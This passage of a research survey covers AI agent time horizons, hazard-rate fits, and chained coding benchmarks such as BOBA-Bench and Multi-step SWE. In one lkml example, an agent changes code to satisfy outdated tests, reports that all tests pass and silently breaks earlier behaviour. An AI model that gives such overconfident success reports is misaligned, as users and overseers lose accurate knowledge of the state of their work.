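At k = 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. At k = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and most were close to 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. Better models had longer horizons but not a lower k.

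These results led Ord to concede, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

The difference between k = 1 and k = 0.6 is large for anyone who needs dependable work. The table applies both values, and METR's logistic curve at β = 1, to a 27-hour horizon.

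| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Logistic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% horizon | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes | 3 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Success on a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones. The 80% horizon falls between about 4 and 9 hours across the three curves, a range narrow enough to be useful, but the 99% horizon varies far more.

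Hamilton fitted k to models released before 2026, and the value may differ for models with 27-hour horizons. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, where an experienced engineer would finish most tasks within an hour. That score is closer to the predictions for k = 1 and the logistic curve than to the 91% predicted for k = 0.6. But the tasks are of a different kind, and models may have memorized some of the fixes.

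METR's data can't show which curve is right. Ord reports that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve but gave a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord still leans slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible description of how things fail, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which tested models on a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems, had the same difficulty. An exponential curve and METR's logistic curve ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar length, so results around the middle of the curve are weak evidence about its ends.

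The choice also affects how long users would wait for dependable agents. With a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon must double about six times to reach the present 50% horizon, which takes 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. With k = 0.6, it must double ten times, which takes about three years if the pace and k stay the same.

### Why a falling hazard rate may come from the tasks

Ord's title says that hazard rates decline "as a task goes on". A declining hazard rate here means that success on four-hour tasks is higher than a constant hazard rate would predict from success on two-hour tasks. The curves use only the length of each task and whether each attempt succeeded, not when an attempt went wrong, so they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

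As Ord pointed out in 2025, differences between tasks could explain that even if each task's hazard rate stays constant during a run. If the rate is high for some tasks and low for others, the average curve flattens for the same reason the failure rate fell in the mixture of easy and harder chains.

Repeated attempts suggest that success depends a great deal on the particular task, not just its length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have ended the same way on only 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of attempts either all succeeded or all failed,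 compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts had been independent, with chances that depended only on the model and the length of the task.

A 50% horizon is therefore closer to meaning that an agent can do about half of the tasks of that length than that it has an even chance on each one. Its chance of success on a particular 27-hour task may be near zero or near one.

### Which criticisms of the horizons hold up

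METR's logistic curve assumes that tasks get harder for models by the same amount with every doubling of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could do the 3-minute tasks could do most of the 30-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

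The spline was better than METR's method at predicting results on unseen tasks, on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without reference to minutes, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's horizons are therefore a good guide to which models are better, even where their values in minutes are doubtful.

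However, their data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off over some range of very long tasks, horizons could jump without a comparable gain in ability.

METR also treats the human times as exact, which is another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from 29 November, found that allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were off by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift in the same direction by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then really be 12 or 62 hours.

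METR also leaves out people who failed when it estimates task lengths. They would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the true lengths are probably greater than METR's. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look too short or too long by the same factor shifts every model's horizon equally and doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that the growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look too short, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the chart shows.

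Choices in the analysis also affect the results, especially when models solve almost everything in the test. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data from before the November update. All four matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

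Despite these caveats, the findings of fast growth and the ranking of models still hold. The exact number of hours is uncertain by a factor of two or more, and the data provide little support for the 99% horizon or for forecasts several years ahead.

### Whether other kinds of work show the same decline

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear measure of success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal research work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

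Those ratios overstate the error in METR's measurements, because Naam used estimated horizons for these models instead of measured ones. The estimates came from a general index of AI capability, converted into hours. The companies' work also differs in kind from METR's tasks. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to apply a horizon from one type of work to another.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared agents on software engineering, web research and document processing. They wrote 396 tasks and sorted them into four groups by the estimated time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. A short software task is a bug fix in one function, while a very long one might be moving a codebase from Python 2 to Python 3. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total.

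Because few runs complete the longest tasks, Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit. They divided each task into three to six weighted parts and added up the weights of the parts the agent got right. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest group of tasks to 0.44 for the longest. At most 44% of runs in the longest group completed their task, since a complete run scores 1 and no run scores below 0.

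On document processing, the score fell only slightly as tasks got longer, from 0.74 to 0.71. The short tasks include converting a table between file formats, and the longest include merging five sets of technical specifications into one consistent document. Models did worse on short document tasks than on short software tasks, but much better on long ones. A person needs hours to read and cross-check many documents, but that time is apparently a poor guide to how hard the task is for a model.

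These results are limited because Khanal and colleagues estimated how long the tasks take humans, and checked those estimates against their own times on only a sample of the tasks. The openly available models they used in early 2026 were also weaker than the best agents of late 2026. They report that the strongest models collapsed into incoherent behaviour ("meltdowns") in up to 19% of runs. That figure is hard to interpret because their detector is triggered by a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five actions, so it could flag an agent that was exploring sensibly and miss one that kept repeating the same command.

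In the study, a harness that gave the agent a memory of earlier events in the run did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered some of them.

### What an hour of human time measures

METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent works for 27 hours. Agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they have less to look up. But even a small fix can take many actions. In the Django example, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions to make a one-line fix.

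Khanal and colleagues recorded two lengths for each task, the human time and the number of tool calls a correct solution should need, after a pilot study showed that the two can differ widely between kinds of work. Knowing an agent's exact chance of error per action would therefore not be enough to calculate its chance of failure per human hour.

The people METR times are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they have never seen the task's code before. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A maintainer who already knows the project might finish a task that METR rates at 27 hours in much less time.

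The horizon is based on the length of individual tasks, not the number of requests. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that would be hard to divide among several people, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes the next problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A software project falls somewhere between a single indivisible task and a set of separate problems, because its requests depend on one another through the code, but a person has already divided the work and described each part.

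Suppose an agent with a 27-hour horizon receives 27 separate one-hour requests, and the results are independent. With a constant hazard rate, it has a 97.5% chance of completing each request and a 50% chance of completing all 27, the same as for one 27-hour task. At k = 0.6, it has a 91% chance of completing each request but only about a 7% chance of completing all 27, although its chance on a single 27-hour task is still 50%. Neither calculation accounts for an agent having to build on its own earlier code, because METR starts every task afresh.

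## Whether agents that solve single requests can complete a series of them

Two chained benchmarks from November 2026, BOBA-Bench and Multi-step SWE, provide most of the evidence on current agents. The requests in BOBA-Bench are for fairly small changes that agents nearly always get right one at a time, so the benchmark directly tests whether success on single requests carries over to a series. The requests in Multi-step SWE are much larger, and agents often fail the first one.

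### How BOBA-Bench builds and grades a chain

Cuadron and Gupta took their requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They went through each project's commits in order, grouping neighbouring commits until each group changed both the code and the tests. They kept a group as a request only if, as in SWE-bench, the developers' change made failing tests pass. Each of the 280 chains has 20 consecutive requests.

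The developers changed 73 lines in the median request, compared with 7 in SWE-bench Verified. The projects are small, and half have fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain begins. Among requests after the first in a chain, 73% use a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced.

The agent receives a description of the required behaviour, typically about 500 words long, but not the developers' code or tests. It works without internet access on a copy of the project whose later history the researchers have removed. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent can learn about earlier requests only from the code and commit history. When it submits, a grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't learn the result or that it is working on a chain. The next request starts from the code the agent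 submitted, whether or not it passed the tests.

In one chain from the Python library lkml, for example, the second request asked for a function that writes a named block as the name followed by an opening brace, and Claude Fable 5 wrote it correctly. The fourth request, handled in a new conversation, only asked the agent to add a function for lists. Two of the project's own tests failed when the agent ran them, because they predated the chain and expected a colon after the name. The agent added the colon, reported that all 87 tests passed and submitted. The list function was correct, but the colon broke hidden tests from the second and third requests. Those tests failed until the agent's work on the seventh request made them pass again, and the chain ended with every test passing.

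### How many chains agents complete

Ten models attempted every chain eight times each and completed 51% of chains on average. A chain counts as completed if its final code passes every hidden test, so the lkml chain is included. Only 39% of first attempts, and 40% of all attempts, completed the chain without a failure along the way.

| Model | Single requests on the developers' code | Requests within chains | Chains completed | Chains completed with no failure on the way |
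|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.7% | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4% | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
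| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Average | 94.5% | 74.1% | 51.4% | 39.6% |

Chains of requests reveal differences between these models even when their single-request scores are nearly the same. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 have the same success rate on the developers' code, but Fable 5 completes 7 percentage points more chains. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, yet it leaves almost two chains in five with a failing test. Among the seven models between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, only two of the 21 possible pairs differ on first attempts by more than chance would explain, so the exact order in the middle of the table means little.

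The harness doesn't explain the low completion rates either. The main runs used mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that lets the model run shell commands. Cuadron and Gupta also ran four of the models on 58 chains in three other harnesses, including Codex. None of the twelve combinations of model and harness completed more chains than the same model did in mini-swe-agent, and five completed clearly fewer.

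Part of the drop comes from failures that tests of the newest request alone would miss. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the agent's change passed all of the new request's tests but broke something that had worked before, as with the colon in lkml.

### Three success rates for a single request

Cuadron and Gupta report three figures for success on single requests, and they measure different things.

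| Figure | Requests it covers | When a request counts as failed |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% pass | A sample of roughly 300 per model, each starting from the developers' correct code | A hidden test for the request fails |
| 66–84% pass | All requests in the first attempt at each chain | One of its own tests fails, or a test from an earlier request still does |
| 3–6% fail | Requests in chains with no failure so far | One of its own tests fails, or a test that used to pass breaks |

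The 95% figure comes closest to what SWE-bench measures, but its sample is selective. The researchers also used that sample to compare the developers' code with the agents' own correct code, so it included a point in a chain only if the model being tested had itself written correct code up to that point, with retries. This could leave out the hardest parts of the chains.

Other results suggest that the selection has little effect. Over the first five requests of a chain, before many chains have dropped out, agents had their first failure on an average of 3.7% of requests. In a separate run, Claude Fable 5 passed 97% of 1,120 attempts at single requests, one from each project.

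Most of the failures counted in the 66–84% figure began at earlier requests. If an agent breaks something at request 9 and the test from that request still fails at request 12, request 12 counts as failed even if the agent does it perfectly. Of the 55,545 requests in the first attempts, 8.6% had a new failure, and another 18.3% counted as failed only because an earlier test was still failing. Comparing 66–84% with 51% therefore understates how much worse agents do in chains, because earlier failures in the chain have already lowered the 66–84% figure.

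The 3–6% failure rate is the one to compound when estimating how often a model gets through a chain without a failure. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is about 2.8%, which gives an estimate of 57% (0.972^20). The actual share on its first attempts was 55.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate is about 6%, which gives an estimate of 29%, and the actual share was 27.5%. The estimate is within 2.9 percentage points of the actual share for every model.

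This agreement is partly circular, because the failure rate comes from the same chains whose survival it predicts. It does show that the rate stays roughly constant along the chain. Compounding the success rate on the developers' code avoids the circularity. The exact average of 94.5% gives 32%, somewhat below the 39% that agents achieved, while rounding the average to 95% gives 36%.

None of these calculations gives the 51%. Agents would have to fail only 3.3% of requests to complete that many chains without a failure. The 51% also includes chains that broke and recovered, like the one from lkml. Of the 2,800 first attempts, 1,697 broke at some point, and 360 of those ended with every test passing.

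Among chains with no earlier failure, the failure rate rose from 3.7% over the first five requests to 5.3% over the last five. This gives no sign that some chains are hard throughout, since the rate would then tend to fall as those chains dropped out. When two models both failed in the same chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if the positions were unrelated. Both results fit Cuadron and Gupta's conclusion that the difficulty lies in particular requests. For someone planning a project, a clean record over ten requests is therefore little reassurance about the next ten.

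### Multi-step SWE and its larger requests

Zeng and colleagues use 69 chains containing 574 requests in total. They give the agent two to four hours for each request and 10 to 60 hours for a whole chain. The first request in one chain is for an interpreter, written in Java, for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua. The fourth includes the instruction "Make it implement Lua 5.4 instead of the release it implements now." The fifth is for version 5.5. Other chains involve following the releases of a database engine, moving an old web application to newer versions of its framework, or speeding up a cryptography library one part at a time.

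The researchers tried to avoid the mismatch between descriptions and tests that spoiled many SWE-bench tasks. Each request refers to something that already defines the right behaviour, such as a published standard, release notes or the original program. Wherever possible, the hidden tests come from the same material. For example, the tests for the Lua chain include the official Lua test suites. Experienced engineers reviewed every chain twice. Many requests come with sample tests that the agent can run, and most chains include an instruction to keep notes for later requests. These agents therefore have more help than those in BOBA-Bench.

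Agents that can solve single requests still rarely complete a series of them. An agent solves a chain of requests only if it passes every one. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of requests and solved 18.5% of chains. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.1% and solved 17.8%, while Grok 4.7 passed 13.9% and solved 1.4%. For 38 of the 69 chains, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts. Running out of time was seldom the cause, since agents came within five minutes of the limit on only 12% of the requests they failed.

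### Where the failures begin

Most attempts fail near the start of a chain. In the first fifth, typically only one or two requests, just 34.9% of attempts were still free of failures. Even for Claude Opus 5.5, the share was only 54.7%, and it fell to 19.2% in the last fifth. In BOBA-Bench, the same model completed the first five requests without a failure in 90.7% of chains.

One reason is that the first request can be the largest. When a chain starts from nothing, the first request is for a complete working system. The reference solution for the first version of the PHP interpreter has about 37,000 lines, and the one for the first version of a Redis-compatible database server has 42,000.

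In the Ethereum chain, the models had to write a program that executes transactions under the rules of the Ethereum blockchain, then update it through 14 versions of those rules. Nine models made 36 attempts in total, of which 15 passed the first request. Between 10 and 16 passed each of the next ten, but only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which introduced new kinds of transactions and cryptographic functions. Three attempts passed all 14. Harder requests, as well as accumulated mistakes, probably contributed to the late drop.

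Multi-step SWE provides less evidence than BOBA-Bench about how agents that can already solve single requests handle a series of them, because many attempts fail on the first request, when the agent has no earlier work of its own to build on. It does show that today's agents still often fail when a single request requires substantial engineering, and that few of them complete a whole series of such requests.

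### How the four kinds of work differ

The chains cover four kinds of work, with very different results.

| Kind of work | Chains | Starting point | Solved, average of nine models | Solved, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization: make existing code faster | 18 | A working but slow library | 15.0% | 45.8% |
| Migration: move old software to newer tools | 13 | An existing application or library | 13.9% | 19.2% |
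| Feature implementation: follow a project's releases | 18 | Usually no working code | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Version upgrade: follow a standard or tool through its versions | 20 | No code | 2.9% | 8.8% |

The ranking may reflect where each chain starts as much as the kind of work. All the optimization and migration chains begin with existing software, while all the version-upgrade chains and 14 of the 18 feature chains begin with an empty or nearly empty folder. An agent in a version-upgrade chain has to write the whole system and then change it repeatedly. Of the 20 version-upgrade chains, 16 were not solved by any model.

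A failed optimization request also does less damage than other failed requests. To pass, the agent's code must give correct results and run faster than the reference solution. In 88% of failed optimization requests, the code gave correct results but was not fast enough. The next request, which usually concerns a different part of the library, could still start from working software.

Models also have different strengths. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of optimization chains, more than any other model, but only 1.3% of version-upgrade chains. GPT-6 Astra solved 5.6% of optimization chains and 17.3% of migrations, which was close to the best result for migrations. An overall solve rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular project.

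### Earlier chained benchmarks

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already compared how agents do the same work in isolation and in sequence. They grouped the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as support for a new library. An agent receives a milestone after submitting the ones that milestone depends on, and its code carries forward, including any mistakes. Scores exceeded 80% when agents started each milestone from the developers' code, but the best score in sequence was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%.

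These scores combine recall, the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, with precision, which compares the number of tests it fixes with the number it breaks. They do not measure the share of requests completed. A milestone has on average 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 34 old ones, about half a percent, gets a precision of 35% and a combined score of 51%. Breaking a small share of the old tests can therefore account for a large drop in the score. Agents fully completed an even smaller share of milestones, at most 13.4%, and most of those came early in the sequence.

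SWE-Milestone identified regressions as the main problem. As the work went on, agents kept implementing new features at a nearly steady pace, but they broke more and more of what already worked. The models it tested date from early 2026 or before, so the size of the drop in performance it measured is out of date. BOBA-Bench shows that newer agents still fail many chains of requests by breaking features that worked.

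*SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses larger requests. For each of its 155 requests, the agent has to implement everything that changed between two releases of a Python package. The 12 chains contain 10 to 17 releases each. The agent builds on its own code from earlier requests, and gets one chance to repair code that doesn't run in the test setup. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the average over nine combinations of model and harness was 44.8%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difficulty comes from chaining, because we'd need results for the same upgrades starting from the developers' code.

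Other benchmarks differ mainly in what happens after a failure. EvoCode-Bench has 26 chains of 5 to 15 rounds and, according to Cuadron and Gupta, stops a chain at the first failed round. StaminaBench, which tests agents over 100 rounds, also stops at the first failure. SWE-STEPS takes its requests from sequences of pull requests in Python projects and, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, carries the agent's code forward from one request to the next. SWE-CI moves from one commit to another in a project's history. As Deng and colleagues describe it, two agents work together and have access to the real tests.

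| Benchmark | Size | After a failed request |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones in 7 projects | The agent continues from its own code |
| SWE-Chain | 155 upgrades in 12 chains | The agent continues, after one repair if the code doesn't run |
| EvoCode-Bench | 26 chains of 5–15 rounds | The chain stops |
| SWE-STEPS | Sequences of pull requests | The agent continues from its own code |
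| SWE-CI | Sequences of commits | The agent continues, with access to the real tests |
| BOBA-Bench | 280 chains of 20 requests | The agent continues and doesn't learn of the failure |
| Multi-step SWE | 69 chains of 5–15 requests | The agent continues from its own code |

A benchmark that stops at the first failure can measure how far agents get without a mistake, as in BOBA-Bench's 39%, but not whether they would have recovered or how much a mistake harms later requests. If the chain continues, the benchmark can measure both, but a late failure may then come from a hard request, clumsy code or an earlier mistake. Only comparisons like Cuadron and Gupta's, which repeat the same request on correct code, can separate these causes.

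### Whether the tests and conditions are fair

Language models wrote the descriptions in BOBA-Bench from the hidden tests, so some failures may reflect flaws in the benchmark rather than in the agents. Before the final round of rewriting, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 attempted the requests starting from the developers' code. For 20% of the requests, neither model succeeded in eight attempts. At least one of these requests appears in 204 of the 280 chains, but most of them must be solvable, because agents working through the chains passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others.

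For a more direct estimate, Cuadron and Gupta had one model classify all 4,787 failed requests and another rerun the suspicious ones. This process attributed 795 failures, or 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or contradicted it. No person has checked these labels. If a sixth of first failures were unfair, removing them would raise the share of chains without a failure from about 40% to 47%. The true effect is probably smaller, since the first model flagged the tests less often at a chain's first failure than at later ones.

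Task descriptions can also affect how many regressions a benchmark finds. On one chain, Lam and colleagues compared a bare statement of each problem with a version that added expectations and constraints. With the fuller version, Claude Opus 4.7's precision rose from 8% to 88%, while the share of new tests it passed rose only from 63% to 66%. GPT-5.5 improved similarly. Agents may therefore break existing behaviour just because they weren't told which parts of it to keep.

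BOBA-Bench lacks another source of that knowledge. In most real projects, the tests for a finished feature stay in the repository, where the next programmer can run them. In BOBA-Bench, only the grader has the developers' tests for earlier requests. The old lkml tests misled Claude Fable 5 because it never received the developers' updated versions. When Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier requests' tests in the repository, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 passed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the next requests. With failure rates of around 5 to 7%, that would remove most of the failures. Some of the gain came from names and conventions in the tests that later requests also relied on. Even so, agents would probably complete many more chains in a project with thorough tests.

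All-or-nothing scoring may make the software look worse than it is. At the end of the median BOBA-Bench chain, the grader runs 72 tests, and the agent fails the whole chain if any one of them fails. A user might not mind that failure, or might fix it in minutes. The scoring could also miss serious problems, because the tests cover only part of what the software does and agents may have broken something else.

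In these benchmarks, nobody uses the software between requests. A user would notice some of the mistakes and report them, and agents complete more chains even when the feedback says only that the work is wrong. The results therefore apply best to agents that work through a list of requests without user feedback.

Memorization could inflate the agents' scores. Nearly all of the changes in BOBA-Bench are older than the models. Given the first 40% of a block of the developers' changes, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14 to 19% of cases. None of them completed measurably more chains in the projects they had memorized, but the results are too uncertain to rule out a difference of 10 percentage points or more. Zeng and colleagues can't rule out memorization either. They checked one optimization chain and found that a median of 9% of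 the lines agents added also appeared in the original library, some of them by coincidence.

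## How mistakes and poor code affect later work

When an agent fails a request late in a project, the cause may be its own earlier work. The earlier code may be wrong, such as a function that returns the wrong total. Or it may be correct but badly written, so that every new feature means changing the same long, confusing function. Tests can catch the first problem but not the second, which somebody has to fix by reorganizing the code.

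### What one unnoticed mistake does to the next request

A silent miss is a request that an agent submits as finished although the hidden tests fail. To measure how silent misses affect later requests, Cuadron and Gupta collected between 130 and 1,451 of them from each of five models on BOBA-Bench. They let each model go on to the next request without telling it about the mistake, and counted that request as failed only if its own tests failed, ignoring any still failing from the earlier request. For comparison, they measured how often the same models failed the next request after getting one right at a similar point in a chain.

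| Model | Next request failed, after a correct one | Next request failed, after a silent miss | The same requests as after a miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |

After one silent miss, the models failed the next request 18 percentage points more often on average. Part of that increase occurs because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. Three of the models failed the same requests 9, 15 and 19 points less often when they worked from the developers' code instead of their own. The broken code therefore explains about half of the increase for Claude Fable 5 and all of it for Kimi K3.

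These estimates are rough. Each model made only two attempts per starting point on the developers' code, and Fable 5 and Kimi K3 ran there with different reasoning settings. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from −2 to 20 points, so its results alone are compatible with no harm. The intervals for the other two models exclude zero.

Unlike the main BOBA-Bench runs, these runs kept the whole chain in one conversation, so the models could have been repeating errors from their own earlier messages. To check, the researchers gave three models the same broken code in a new conversation. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 failed about as often as before, and Fable 5 failed 4 points more often, so the harm came from the code rather than the earlier messages.

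Even when the next request didn't touch the failed request's code, models failed 14 to 26 points more often than on the developers' code. Few cases fall into this group, though, and the interval for Fable 5 runs from 6 to 52 points.

Agents also do worse as earlier failures accumulate. In the main runs, Claude Opus 5 passed 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was failing, 92.2% when one was, 86.0% when two were and 61.1% when three or more were. All ten models showed the same steady decline, though GLM-5.3 still passed 82.9% of requests with three or more earlier failures. This is not a controlled comparison, because requests with several earlier failures come late in chains that were already going badly.

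Opus 5's first drop was 3.6 points, much smaller than the 18 points in the experiment. One reason is that the 3.6-point figure covers every request handled while one earlier request was failing, not just the request right after the mistake. In the one-conversation runs, Fable 5 failed 22% of the requests that came right after a failed one, but only 13% of all later requests handled while one earlier request was failing.

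Agents rarely fix their earlier mistakes. The models got 14% to 33% of failed tests to pass again, usually within one or two requests, so a mistake that lasts longer will probably remain at the end. Claude Opus 5 had the smallest share, although it completed more chains than any model except Opus 5.5. One mistake can break many tests, so the share of mistakes repaired may differ from these figures.

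### How a mistake spreads

An invented example shows how one mistake can carry through three requests. A team is using an agent to build a program that tracks household spending. The first request asks for a function that reads purchases from a file and skips any row without a price. The agent's function instead records those rows with a price of 0. The tests the agent wrote pass because they include no such rows.

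The second request asks for the average purchase per month. In a new conversation, the agent writes a correct averaging function, but the averages come out too low because the list contains rows that should not be there. The third request asks for a printed list of all purchases. The agent notices the odd zeros and hides every purchase with a price of 0, including items that really were free. Fixing the first function now would correct the averages, but the free items would still be missing from the printed list.

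Cuadron and Gupta had language models label the failed requests, and the labels also suggest how real mistakes arise. According to the labels, 31% of the failures came from agents breaking behaviour that the request hadn't asked them to change. In 18%, the agent left out part of the description. In 14%, the new code computed the wrong result, and in 11% it was correct but the program never reached it, for example because the agent had connected it to a similar function instead of the one in the request. These shares are rough, since in an earlier round two models chose the same label for only 55% of the failures they both judged. The researchers also list agents' trust in their own tests as a cause, but this explains why mistakes go unnoticed more than how they arise.

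The test results are firmer evidence of how chains first go wrong. In 44% of first failures, the agent's change broke something that used to work. Of these changes, 85% broke behaviour added or changed for an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. The agent had written that code itself, but it no longer had the conversation or the tests. Only 21% of later failures broke something that used to work. In most of the others, the agent got the new request wrong, as one would expect if new features were built on faulty code.

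One chain from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, shows how reasonable such a mistake can look. The eighth request was for three decorators, which are labels written above a function that change what the program does with it. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone, and GPT-5.6 got this right. The ninth request was to let the three decorators work together on one function, and it did not mention using one alone.

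In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked for existing behaviour to preserve. It found that the latest commit had added the decorators and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered a command when used alone. The new request's test passed, but two tests from the eighth request failed and were still failing at the end of the chain. Half of all graded attempts by the ten models passed this request, so the description did not make the mistake inevitable.

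### Whether correct agent code is harder to build on

To test the second explanation, that agents' code is correct but badly written, researchers need to compare correct agent code with correct human code. Cuadron and Gupta did this for eleven models. Each model worked through the first 4, 9 or 14 requests of a chain, retrying each request until its code passed the hidden tests. It then attempted the next request eight times on its own code and eight times on the developers' code.

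The models did almost as well on their own code. The difference ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, averaging 1 point worse. It was larger than chance would explain only for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. It also didn't grow steadily with the amount of agent code. Fable 5 did 1.4 points worse on its own code after 4 requests, 1.4 points better after 9 and 3.3 points worse after 14.

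The comparison could understate the harm, however. Most of the requests were easy enough that code quality hardly mattered. All eight attempts succeeded on both versions for 72% to 91% of the starting points, depending on the model. The comparison also needed correct agent code to start from, so 40 to 64 of the 140 projects dropped out entirely for each model. If agents write their worst code in the projects they struggle with, the true difference is larger than 1 point.

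Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger difference using CodeThread, a method that turns one benchmark task into two steps. They take tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks, and delete the bodies of some functions in the project's code. An agent first writes the missing code from a description. If its version passes the existing tests without already solving the original issue, the agent then attempts that issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human version. The benchmark's usual tests grade both attempts.

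Four models could attempt 406 of the tasks in both versions. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) |

The average drop was about 5.5 points, but GPT-5 had none. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Agent code caused a larger drop when the second step reorganized existing code (8.2 points on average) or added a feature (6.3 points) than when it fixed a bug (4.1 points).

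Each model attempted each version only once, so luck contributed to many of the individual results. In 454 cases, a model solved the issue on one version but not the other. If authorship made no difference, about half of these failures should have been on agent code, but 64% were.

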